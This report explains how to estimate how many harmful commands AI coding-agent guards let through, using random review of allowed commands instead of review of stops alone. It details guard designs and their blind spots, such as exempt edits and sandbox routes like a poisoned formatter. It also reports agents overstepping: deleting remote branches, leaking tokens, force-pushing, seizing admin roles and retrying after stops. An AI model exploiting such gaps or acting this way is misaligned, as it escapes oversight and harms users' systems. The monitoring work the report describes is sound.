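# Estimating how many harmful commands an AI command guard lets through: random spot checks against review of stopped commands

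## What a command guard does and which error rates describe it

A command guard is a classifier that examines each command an AI agent proposes and either stops it or allows it to run. Anthropic and OpenAI released guards for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in the spring of 2026. Like every classifier, a guard makes two kinds of error: it stops some harmless commands, which people notice because the work stalls, and it allows some harmful ones, which can go unnoticed. Teams that run a guard usually review what it stopped and little or none of what it allowed, so they often cannot say how many harmful commands got through. To estimate that number, a team has to know which commands the guard examines and which fraction to measure.

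### Why a classifier took over from the approval prompt

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that runs the model's commands on a computer. When a user asks for something, such as a fix for a failing test, the model issues a command, and the program runs it and returns the output to the model. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. In this report, a "command" is any action the model tells the program to take, including a line for the shell (the text interface through which programmers run software), a file edit, a web request, or a call to an outside service.

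Most commands are routine, but the exceptions can be harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a production database. Each agent took initiative that the user had not intended, without any attacker being involved. Agents can also mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or follow hostile instructions planted in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection.

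Whether a command is harmful therefore depends partly on what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent began deleting the remote ones, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user had named the remote branches, the same command would have been fine.

The older safeguard is the approval prompt, in which the program pauses before a risky command and asks the user whether to run it. There was good reason to doubt this safeguard even before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier security research in which few users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed software, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Agent prompts add another difficulty because the information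 a person needs to judge a command may be elsewhere in the session.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands deserved approval, so this figure alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a purpose-built environment with none of their own code at stake, so developers working on their own code may do somewhat better. The setting is a less likely explanation for the decline over a session. Software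 practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said that they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

Even an attentive user may have too little information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

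Many users get rid of the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run unprompted. The rule often covers an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A guard is meant mainly for these users. It decides whether commands run, so the user doesn't have to, and interrupts only when it stops something.

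### How two deployed guards work

Claude Code's guard is part of auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the fixed order of checks that each command goes through. Rules written by the user or the organisation come first and settle most of the commands they match. Next, the program approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory. Anthropic says it exempts these edits because they are routine and people can review them afterwards through version control, which records every change to the code. With a few exceptions, everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

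The classifier is a language model, and in Anthropic's original design it works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a command, a slower check reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before giving a verdict. The guard stops a command only if both stages flag it, so the allowed commands include both those the filter cleared and those it flagged but the slower check released. The slower check removes most of the needless stops but lets a few more dangerous commands through.

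Anthropic also restricts the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's commands. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose or the output of its tools, so that a persuasive justification or hostile text on a web page can't influence its decision. After a stop, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three stops in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return.

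OpenAI's guard, Auto-review, reviews requests to go beyond a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on what a program can reach. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, with the network switched off. Commands within those limits run without review. When the agent needs to go further, it submits a request, and a second Codex agent approves or denies it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer gets a compact transcript, which usually includes tool outputs and the main agent's visible updates, both of which Anthropic's original design withholds. The reviewer can also run read-only checks.

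Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox without review by the guard. The guard reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued with a safer approach, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

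The two designs differ in which commands they check. A shell command that deletes a folder inside the project normally goes to the classifier under auto mode. Under Auto-review, the same command can run unchecked because it never leaves the sandbox.

### Four outcomes, four rates

Every command a guard examines is either harmful or harmless, and the guard either stops it or allows it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and describe a month in which a company's guard examined 100,000 commands.

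| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Stopped** | 400 (caught) | 600 (false alarms) | 1,000 |
| **Allowed** | 100 (misses) | 98,900 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The company's security team reviewed all 1,000 stops, so it knows the top row. It knows only the total number of allowed commands, 99,000, and is unaware that 100 of them were misses.

Four rates describe the guard's errors, and each divides one cell of the table by a different total.

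| Rate | Definition | In the invented month |
|---|---|---:|
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all harmful commands examined | 100 / 500 = 20% |
| Omission rate | misses ÷ all allowed commands | 100 / 99,000 ≈ 0.1% |
| Precision | harmful stops ÷ all stops | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| False positive rate | harmless stops ÷ all harmless commands examined | 600 / 99,500 ≈ 0.6% |

The miss rate measures the guard's safety as the probability that it lets a harmful command run when an agent proposes one. Other fields more often quote its complement, recall or sensitivity, which is 80% here. Anthropic calls the miss rate the false-negative rate and put it at 17% on a small set of real cases.

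The miss rate and the omission rate count the same 100 commands, but the miss rate is about 200 times the omission rate because harmful commands are rare. Without a guard, all 100,000 commands would have run, including the 500 harmful ones, for an omission rate of 0.5%. Any guard that does better than chance on this traffic will therefore have an omission rate between zero and 0.5%. With this guard, 99.9% of the commands the company allowed were harmless, compared with 99.5% if the guard had been switched off.

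To get from the omission rate to the miss rate, a team also needs the number of harmful commands that the guard caught:

miss rate = (omission rate × allowed commands) / (omission rate × allowed commands + harmful stops)

In the invented month, multiplying the omission rate by the 99,000 allowed commands gives 100 misses. The guard also stopped 400 harmful commands, so the miss rate is 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. If only 25 of the 1,000 stopped commands had been harmful, the omission rate would not change, but the miss rate would be 100 / 125, or 80%, and the guard would be stopping only one in five harmful commands.

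Precision and the false positive rate can differ just as widely. Six in ten stops were false alarms, which would exasperate anyone reviewing the stops, but developers met a false alarm on only about six in every thousand harmless commands. Neither rate includes misses, so a guard can score well on both while letting most harmful commands through.

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it examines, but this approval rate doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. An excellent guard would have the same rate if nearly all the requests were harmless, and so would a guard that approved nearly everything regardless of content.

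### Commands the guard never examines

All four rates describe the commands that reached the guard. In both deployed designs a great deal of activity never does.

Under auto mode, the largest groups of actions exempt from the classifier are read-only actions and edits in the working directory, apart from writes to certain protected files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested Claude Code version 2.1.288, describes the same exemption for file operations. Users' own allow rules exempt further actions. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as those allowing any Python command, but keeps narrow ones, and Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still pass a destructive argument its author did not foresee. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of the rules, which makes the agent slower. When the agent uses a feature named Code Mode to write a program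 that calls tools, the classifier examines the program once and not the individual calls. Commands that would wipe a critical location such as the home folder also bypass the classifier by default, though no allow rule can approve them.

Codex exempts some commands from the guard's review both inside and outside the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) describes rules at the company that let common benign commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without approval. Inside the sandbox, harm is limited but still possible. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent planting malicious code in a locally installed copy of a text formatter. If the user's editor runs that formatter whenever a file is saved, the code executes outside the sandbox without the guard having reviewed any command.

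The whole system's miss rate can therefore differ from the guard's. Suppose that in the invented month the agents also made file edits that skipped the guard, and that 125 of those edits were harmful. The guard's miss rate is still 20%, but 225 of the system's 625 harmful actions went through, which is 36%. No random sample from the guard's log of allowed commands would include those 125 edits, because they are not in the log. The share of actions that skip the guard can be large. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where 93 of 253 state-changing actions were file edits that skipped the classifier, and it counted every unsafe one as a miss.

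A guard can also miss a harmful command that the system as a whole still stops, because the guard is rarely the only safeguard. For example, if the guard wrongly allows a push to a protected branch, the server that hosts the code may still refuse it.

Retries complicate the comparison further because these rates measure individual commands, not outcomes. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents tend to look for another path after a refusal. If an agent tries to delete a shared database in four different ways and the guard stops three of them, the guard has a 25% miss rate on those commands, but the agent still deletes the database.

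## Why reviewing only the stopped commands hides the misses

The guard's 40% precision in the invented month has no sampling error, because the company's security team reviewed every stopped command. The miss rate also depends on how many of the 99,000 allowed commands were harmful, and the team reviewed none of those.

Medical researchers often face the same problem. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, discuss algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. The flagged group is usually small, so researchers often read the full chart of every flagged patient and few or none of the others. They then know precision exactly, and all the sampling uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the cases the algorithm missed. Many studies leave sensitivity out or estimate it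 from a small set of unflagged charts chosen for convenience.

### What the stops leave open

The miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 99,000 allowed commands was harmful, to 99.6% (99,000 / 99,400), if all of them were. The upper figure is implausible, but reviewing the stopped commands can't rule it out or show which of the more plausible rates is correct. The rate would be 20% with 100 misses, 50% with 400, and 80% with 1,600. Even with 1,600 misses, more than 98% of the allowed commands would have been harmless, so the month might have seemed ordinary.

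Statisticians call such limits identification bounds. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to grade language models' answers when people can check only some of them, distinguishes these bounds from confidence intervals. A confidence interval describes the error from random sampling, and it narrows as the sample grows. Identification bounds describe what the checked items establish without any assumption about the rest. Reviewing more stopped commands doesn't narrow them, so after a year of reviewing every stop, the company would know no more about its miss rate than it did after the first month.

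Outside information can narrow the bounds. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, mention a method for medical studies that check nobody with a negative test result. It makes up for the missing results with an estimate of how common the disease is. For a guard, the equivalent is the share of all proposed commands that are harmful. If the company assumes 0.5%, the guard would have missed 100 of 500 harmful commands, a miss rate of 20%. Assuming 0.42% gives 20 misses and a rate of about 5%, while assuming 1% gives 600 misses and a rate of 60%. A team that has never sampled its traffic has little reason to prefer one of these assumptions to another.

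The number of stops is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's developer tools team found a stop in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and cites this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect. The figure shows that the guard is active but, like Auto-review's approval rate, it doesn't show how often the guard is wrong.

### When a few misses come to light

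Teams learn of some misses through complaints, such as when a developer finds a shared folder gone or a colleague asks how an access token ended up in a log. Suppose complaints reveal 2 of the 100 misses in the invented month. The team then knows of 402 harmful commands, 400 that the guard stopped and 2 that it allowed. From these it would calculate a miss rate of 2/402, or about 0.5%, when the true rate is 100/500, or 20%.

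This error is called verification bias: the guard's own verdict largely decides which commands get their true label checked. Its size follows from three quantities. Let *m* be the true miss rate, *a* the share of caught harmful commands that the team verifies, and *b* the share of missed ones that it verifies. Out of *H* harmful commands, the team's record will contain *bmH* misses and *a*(1 − *m*)*H* catches. Dividing the misses by the total, *H* cancels:

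apparent miss rate = mb / (mb + (1 − m)a)

In the invented month, *m* is 0.2, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.02, so the apparent miss rate is 0.004 / 0.804, or 0.5%. The ratio of misses to catches in the record is the true ratio multiplied by *b*/*a*. The true ratio was 100 to 400, but the team found only a fiftieth of the misses, so the record has 2 misses and 400 catches. The apparent rate is right only when *a* and *b* are equal, unless the guard catches everything or nothing.

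With full review of stops and complaints that reveal 2% of misses, guards of very different quality look like this:

| True miss rate | Apparent miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 7.4% |

A guard that let four in five harmful commands run would appear to stop more than nine in ten.

A team could correct the error if it knew *b*, but *b* is the number of known misses divided by the number of all misses, and the team doesn't know how many misses there are in all. *b* can also change while the guard stays the same. If the company makes problems easier to report, and complaints reveal 10 misses instead of 2, the apparent miss rate rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. *b* also depends on the kind of harm. People notice a deleted database quickly but may never notice a copied password, so a guard that mostly misses harms that are hard to notice will appear to have a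 lower miss rate than one that misses the same number of obvious ones.

Other ways of collecting harmful commands depend less on the guard's verdict. The 52 real cases behind Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from sessions in which an employee denied a command or which were later flagged. The guard didn't have to stop a command for it to be included, so the sample need not favour catches over misses as a review of stopped commands does, although it does favour harm that somebody noticed.

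Selective checking can also skew a comparison between two safeguards. Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A harmful action of at least production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Whether this gap holds across all sessions depends on how the pipeline chose which ones to flag. If it flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if both modes allowed the same amount of harm.

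### The same problem in diagnostic testing

Medical statisticians studied this problem decades before anyone built a command guard. A diagnostic test gives a quick result, and a slower or more invasive examination, called the reference standard, establishes whether the patient has the disease. Doctors are more likely to order that examination after a positive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only when a man's blood level of a protein called PSA is above a set threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

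Ransohoff and Feinstein described the resulting error in 1978 as work-up bias. Begg and Greenes treated it as verification bias in a 1983 *Biometrics* paper, where they warned that leaving out unverified patients can seriously distort a test's measured accuracy, and derived a correction. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Begg and Greenes of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

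*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a worked example in which the bias inflates a test's sensitivity. Of 1,000 people, 100 have a disease. The test catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors then examine all 170 people who tested positive and 10% of the 830 who tested negative. Those examined include 80 sick people whom the test caught and 2 whom it missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, when it is really 80%. Precision (47%) and the share of negative results that are correct (98%) are the same among the people examined as among all 1,000.

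Precision and the share of wrong negatives, which corresponds to a guard's omission rate, stay accurate because each compares sick and healthy people who had the same test result. Examining a random tenth of the negatives reduces the sick and the healthy among them in the same proportion, on average, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Sensitivity is distorted because it compares sick people across the two results, and the doctors examined all of the positives but only a tenth of the negatives.

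Begg and Greenes's correction restores the balance by scaling each group back up to its full size. As de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it assumes that the decision to verify is in effect random among patients with the same test result. Statisticians call the unverified labels "missing at random", even though patients with positive results may be far more likely to get the examination. The term means that the disease itself has no further influence on who is examined, once the test result and anything else on record that affected the choice are taken into account. Arifin and Yusof contrast this with two other cases. If even the test result plays no part in the choice, the labels are missing completely at random, and there is no bias to correct. If the choice depends on the disease, or on something unrecorded that goes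 with it, the labels are missing not at random, and the simple correction fails.

A random sample of allowed commands satisfies the assumption, but complaints violate it badly, because people complain about a command when it seems to have done damage. Suppose that users in the invented month complained about 10 allowed commands, of which 2 proved harmful. Then 20% of the allowed commands the team checked were harmful, about 200 times the true omission rate. UCSF's *Effect of verification bias on predictive value* (2016), a draft for a textbook, describes the same problem in medicine, where patients who get the full examination despite a negative test usually had some other worrying sign, so negative results look less reliable than they are. If the company corrected for unchecked commands by applying the 20% to all 99,000 allowed commands, it would estimate 19,800 misses and a miss rate of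 98%. Without that correction, it would estimate a miss rate of 0.5% from the same ten complaints.

An extension that the statistician Zhou published in 1993 can handle this situation, but for the guard it requires knowing how many times more likely a harmful allowed command is to attract a complaint than a harmless one. In the invented month this ratio is about 250, since users complained about 2 of the 100 misses and 8 of the 98,900 harmless commands. Entering 250 gives the right miss rate, but the company can't know this ratio. If it guessed 100, it would get a miss rate of 38%, and if it guessed 1,000, about 6%. Alonzo notes that medical researchers seldom know these ratios either.

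Bias in which commands get checked is easier to correct when the reasons for checking them are recorded. If reviewers look more often at allowed commands that touch production systems, and those commands are more often harmful, the raw omission rate among the reviewed commands will be too high. But the log shows which commands touched production, so the team can correct each group separately, as long as it chose commands at random within each group.

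de Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test the assumption with the data at hand, because the test would need the very information that is missing. A team that picks commands with a random number generator doesn't have to test it, since the method of selection makes it true. Doctors often can't do the same. When a scan for spread of oesophageal cancer shows no suspicious spots, there is nowhere to take a biopsy, and doctors consider it unethical to put low-risk patients through an invasive examination for blood clots in the lungs. A reviewer can open an allowed command in the log as easily as a stopped one, assuming the log keeps enough of the session to judge it.

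### How tuning on stops can increase the misses

Suppose the company decides that 600 false alarms a month are too many and relaxes one of the guard's rules. For simplicity, assume the next month's traffic is identical.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stops | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful stops | 400 | 350 |
| False alarms | 600 | 150 |
| Precision | 40% | 70% |
| Misses | 100 | 150 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 30% |

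The stop review covers the first four rows, and on those the change looks like a clear success. Developers get a quarter as many false alarms, and a stop is now much more likely to deserve attention. The number of harmful stops has also fallen by 50. This could mean that the guard is missing more harmful commands or that the agents proposed fewer, and a team that reviews only stops can't tell which.

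Claude Code's two-stage guard is a real example of this trade-off. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic staff, adding the slower second check cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real dangerous actions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. If the false positive rates and the miss rates for real actions held in the invented month, the second check would raise precision from about 5% to 51%, while misses would rise from 33 to 85. Anthropic could measure both changes because it had collected dangerous actions separately and tested the guard on them with and without the second check.

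Accepting more misses in order to stop fewer harmless commands may well be worth it. A guard that stopped thousands of harmless commands a month would drive many users to switch it off, and then it would catch nothing. But in the example, the company's quieter guard let through 50 more harmful commands, and the monthly report didn't show the increase.

Repeating the review makes the problem worse because every mistake reviewers can find among the stopped commands is a false alarm, and the usual fix for a false alarm is to make the guard more permissive. Reviewers don't see the misses that would justify a stricter rule, so they can loosen the guard month after month and see precision improve almost every time.

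Precision can also fall when the guard is working as well as before. If a better-behaved agent proposed 250 harmful commands a month instead of 500, the original guard would catch 200 of them and still raise about 600 false alarms. Precision would drop from 40% to 25%, even though the miss rate would stay at 20% and half as many harmful commands would get through.

A team can count the misses that a rule change would add without sampling any allowed commands, if the company runs the old and new versions on the same commands before switching. In the example, the new version would allow 500 commands that the old one stopped. The team has already reviewed those and found 50 harmful, so it knows that the change would add 50 misses. It still doesn't know about the 100 harmful commands that both versions allow, and it can't make this comparison once the company retires the old rule.

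### What reviewing stops is good for

Reviewing stopped commands remains the right way to deal with false alarms. It gives an exact count of them and shows which rules or kinds of command produce the most. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in production to keep Auto-review from getting in users' way, including rejection rates, added delay, user overrides and the commands it flags most often. OpenAI uses separate exercises, in which people and AI systems try to fool the reviewer, to look for harmful actions that slip through.

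Stopped commands also show what agents try to do. Anthropic describes three cases that its guard stopped inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of graphics processors during training runs. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. A team can turn such cases into tests, or look for similar commands among those the guard allowed. The resulting list of dangers will still lack any kind of harm that the guard never recognises.

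Some stops call for a quick response, because a harmful command may come from an agent that is following an attacker's instructions and is still running with access to the same files and passwords. Both deployed guards act on repeated stops. Auto mode ends the process when it has no user to prompt, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex halts the run, partly to discourage the agent from gaming the reviewer. An investigator who then reads the whole session may find harmful commands that the guard allowed earlier. The team should fix the damage and record how it found each miss, because misses found this way, like those found through complaints, are not a random sample.

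Reviewing the stopped commands also shows how many of them were harmful, 400 in the invented month. The company will need that number for any estimate of the miss rate.

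## How a random sample of allowed commands gives a miss rate

The company knows that 400 of the commands it stopped were harmful. It doesn't know how many of the 99,000 it allowed were harmful, but it can estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of the allowed commands.

### From the sample to the miss rate

The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the commands the guard allowed, *N*.
2. Pick *n* of them at random and review each one. Let *k* be the number that turn out to be harmful.
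3. Estimate the misses as *N* × *k*/*n*.
4. Divide the estimated misses by the sum of the estimated misses and the harmful stops.

Suppose the company reviews 1,000 of the 99,000 allowed commands and finds 1 harmful. At that rate, it estimates 99 misses in total. Since the guard stopped 400 harmful commands, the estimated miss rate is 99 / (99 + 400), or 19.8%. The true figures are 100 misses and 20%, but the close match is partly luck. The estimate would have been 0% if the sample had contained no harmful commands, and 33% if it had contained two.

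The method works because reviewers see a random sample of the allowed commands. Every allowed command has the same 1 in 99 chance of selection, so on average the sample has the same proportion of harmful commands as the log.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) sets out the same calculation for document searches, where the misses are relevant documents that a search failed to retrieve. The calculation also suits content moderation. For *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) built a simple keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million online comments that already had labels. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic. About 67,000 of the comments it left up, or 4.1%, were also toxic. The filter therefore missed two thirds of the toxic comments, although it classified nearly 95%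 of all comments correctly.

Averaged across samples, the estimated number of misses is correct, but the estimated miss rate is slightly off because the number of misses appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. In Webber's example, a search finds 25% of the relevant documents, but samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents give an average estimate of 31%. Similarly, across all possible samples of 1,000 in the invented month, the average estimated miss rate would be about 17% when the true rate is 20%, making the guard look better than it is. Larger samples reduce this error.

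### Weighting, and the mistake of pooling raw counts

Another way to do the calculation is to give each reviewed command a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being reviewed. The statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published this method in 1952. The company reviewed every stop, so each stop has a weight of 1. Each sampled allowed command had a 1 in 99 chance of being reviewed, so it has a weight of 99 and represents itself and 98 others that nobody reviewed.

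| | Reviewed | Chance of review | Weight | Harmful | Weighted harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Stopped** | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| **Allowed** | 1,000 | 1/99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

The weighted total is 499 harmful commands, of which 99 are misses, so the miss rate is again 19.8%. The weights of all 2,000 reviewed commands should add up to the month's traffic, and they do (1,000 + 99,000 = 100,000).

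In *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain that weighting gives unbiased estimates of totals even when items have different chances of selection, as long as those chances are known and none is zero. A team can therefore sample some kinds of command more heavily than others, as a later section describes.

Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias gives the same answer. It multiplies the share of harmful commands among the reviewed stops by the number of stops, does the same for the allowed commands, and compares the two:

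sensitivity = (400/1,000 × 1,000) / (400/1,000 × 1,000 + 1/1,000 × 99,000) = 400/499 ≈ 80.2%

The miss rate is the remaining 19.8%.

Choosing the allowed commands at random removes the verification bias described in the previous section only if the team also scales up the result. Leaving out the scaling is a common mistake. The company's review records contain 401 harmful commands, 400 stopped and 1 allowed, so the miss rate without scaling would be 1/401, or 0.2%. This is too low because the team reviewed all of the stopped commands but only 1 in 99 of the allowed ones.

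The pooled figure also rises as the company reviews more allowed commands. If it reviewed 10,000 and found 10 harmful, pooling would give 10/410, or 2.4%, while the correct calculation would still give 99 misses.

Alonzo describes a medical study in which scaling made a large difference. Of 487 emergency patients who had an ultrasound test for heart disease, only 78 also had the definitive examination. Among those 78, the test had caught 43 of 58 cases, a sensitivity of 74%. Begg and Greenes's correction lowered the estimate to 24%. The corrected figure may be too low, because more than half of the examined patients with a negative test had the disease, which suggests doctors had picked the ones who looked ill.

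### How to draw the sample

Lawyers have worked out detailed rules for this kind of sampling, because each side in a lawsuit needs to know whether the other has handed over most of the relevant documents. One set comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois on how the parties should search their files. Maura Grossman, the special master in that case, later adapted the rules with Gordon Cormack in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020). Most of the rules also apply to a command guard.

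**The estimate needs a complete log of what the guard allowed.** Both legal protocols depend on a complete collection of documents, and the formula likewise depends on a complete log. *N* must count exactly the commands from which the team drew the sample. For example, the company's log might also contain 300,000 read-only actions that never went to the guard. If the company includes them in *N* but samples only commands the guard examined, it will estimate 399 misses and a miss rate of 50%, which are both too high. Gaps in the log make the estimates too low, especially if harmful commands are more likely to be missing. A command that wipes a machine may also wipe the log stored there, so the logging system should record each command somewhere else before it runs.

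The logging system should choose which allowed commands to review, because a person scrolling through the log would tend to stop at whatever looked odd. The system can generate a random number for each allowed command and mark about 1 in 99 for review. Reviewers may find other harmful commands while reading the session around a sampled one. The team should deal with the damage but leave those commands out of *k*. Adding one would double the estimate to 198 misses and raise the estimated miss rate to 33%.

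The company should fix the sampling rate in advance. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own search have a "perverse incentive" to use a small sample, since it is less likely to reveal anything they missed. If the company reviewed only 100 allowed commands, it would find no misses about nine times in ten and could report a miss rate of zero. It would also distort the estimate if it stopped as soon as it found a harmful command, or continued until the result looked better. Grossman and Cormack's model protocol sets the sample sizes beforehand at 400 documents that the search identified as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded.

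**Reviewers need the session saved with each sampled command.** In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. A reviewer who saw only the command couldn't tell whether the user had authorised it. Reviewers also need the earlier tool output, which Anthropic's original classifier doesn't receive. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the output may show whether the agent found the job in a query or made up the identifier. When the main agent delegates a task to a second agent, reviewers need the main session as well, because the second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, and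 everything it does can look authorised.

**Hard-to-judge commands should stay in the sample.** Some commands will be hard to judge, perhaps because a script no longer exists or part of the session is missing. If reviewers swap them for easier ones, the sample no longer represents the traffic. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* (Gravitt, Paul and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar problem in a cervical cancer screening study in India. The researchers offered a full examination to a random 20% of the women, whatever their test results. Of the 114 women in that group who needed a biopsy, 61 refused. To correct for this, the researchers had to assume that women who refused were as likely to have the disease as women with the same test results who accepted.

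A team can instead keep the undecided commands in the sample and calculate the miss rate twice, counting them all as harmless and then all as harmful. Suppose reviewers of the 1,000 allowed commands find 1 harmful and can't decide about 10. The estimated miss rate is 19.8% if all 10 are harmless and 73% if all 10 are harmful. The company should try to recover the missing scripts and sessions before reporting either figure.

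Reviewers shouldn't see the guard's verdict, because a reviewer who knows that the guard stopped a command may be more likely to call it harmful. Grossman and Cormack therefore mix documents from every group, put them in random order and hide the earlier decisions from the reviewer. Gravitt and colleagues hid only some of this information. The examining doctor didn't know a woman's individual test results, but did know that every woman called back had tested positive on at least one test. For a guard, the team has to cut off the session the reviewer sees just before the verdict, because a refusal message or the command's output would reveal it.

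Mixing also means judging the stops again, because the company's security team knew the guard had stopped them when it first reviewed them. The company could mix a random 500 of the 1,000 stops with the 1,000 allowed commands, then double the number of harmful stops found. If the reviewers judged 180 of the 500 harmful, the company would estimate 360 harmful stops. With 99 estimated misses, the miss rate would be 99/(99 + 360), or 22%. Reviewers can still make mistakes when they don't know the guard's verdict, which a later section covers.

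### Commands, attempts and sessions

The formula works for any unit, as long as the team counts stopped and allowed commands in the same one. The simplest unit is whatever the guard judges as a whole. Anthropic's classifier, for example, treats several shell commands joined by "&&" as one action, so a log that splits them would record one verdict as several entries.

A guard team should normally keep duplicate commands, because the user may have authorised a command in one session and not in another, and each run can do damage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, by contrast, told the parties to remove duplicate documents before searching. When duplicates are kept, the miss rate can depend heavily on a few sessions. If an agent stuck in a loop produced 60 of the month's 100 misses, fixing that one problem would more than halve the number of misses. Recording the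 session of every sampled command helps the team notice such clusters.

Retries can make the guard look better than it is, because each further harmful command that the guard stops adds to the harmful stops. Suppose that the 400 harmful stops in the invented month came from only 200 attempts to do something harmful, and that 40 of those attempts eventually succeeded. The other 60 misses were attempts that succeeded at once. Assuming one miss per successful attempt, there were 260 attempts, of which 100 succeeded:

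| Unit | Harm got through | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Attempt | 100 | 260 | 38% |

Both rates are correct. The first measures how often the guard lets a single harmful command through, and the second measures how often an agent that sets out to do something harmful ends up doing it. To estimate the second, reviewers have to read on after each stopped harmful command and link any retries to the original attempt. They should do this after the blind review, because the rest of the session reveals whether the guard stopped the command.

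A team can also sample whole sessions and estimate how many contained harm that the guard missed. It should draw from a list of sessions, not from the log of commands. If it picked random commands and reviewed the sessions they came from, each draw would be 200 times as likely to pick a session with 200 allowed commands as a session with one. Sampling sessions also takes a lot of reviewing. If the average session had 50 allowed commands, 1,000 reviews would cover only about 20 sessions, and the estimate would usually be less precise than one from 1,000 commands scattered across the month.

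Reading whole sessions helps reviewers judge harm that no single command causes. For example, an agent might copy a customer database to a temporary folder, compress the copy under a bland file name and upload it to a public website. A reviewer who judged each command separately might consider all three routine. If the reviewer instead marked all three as harmful, one leak would count as three misses.

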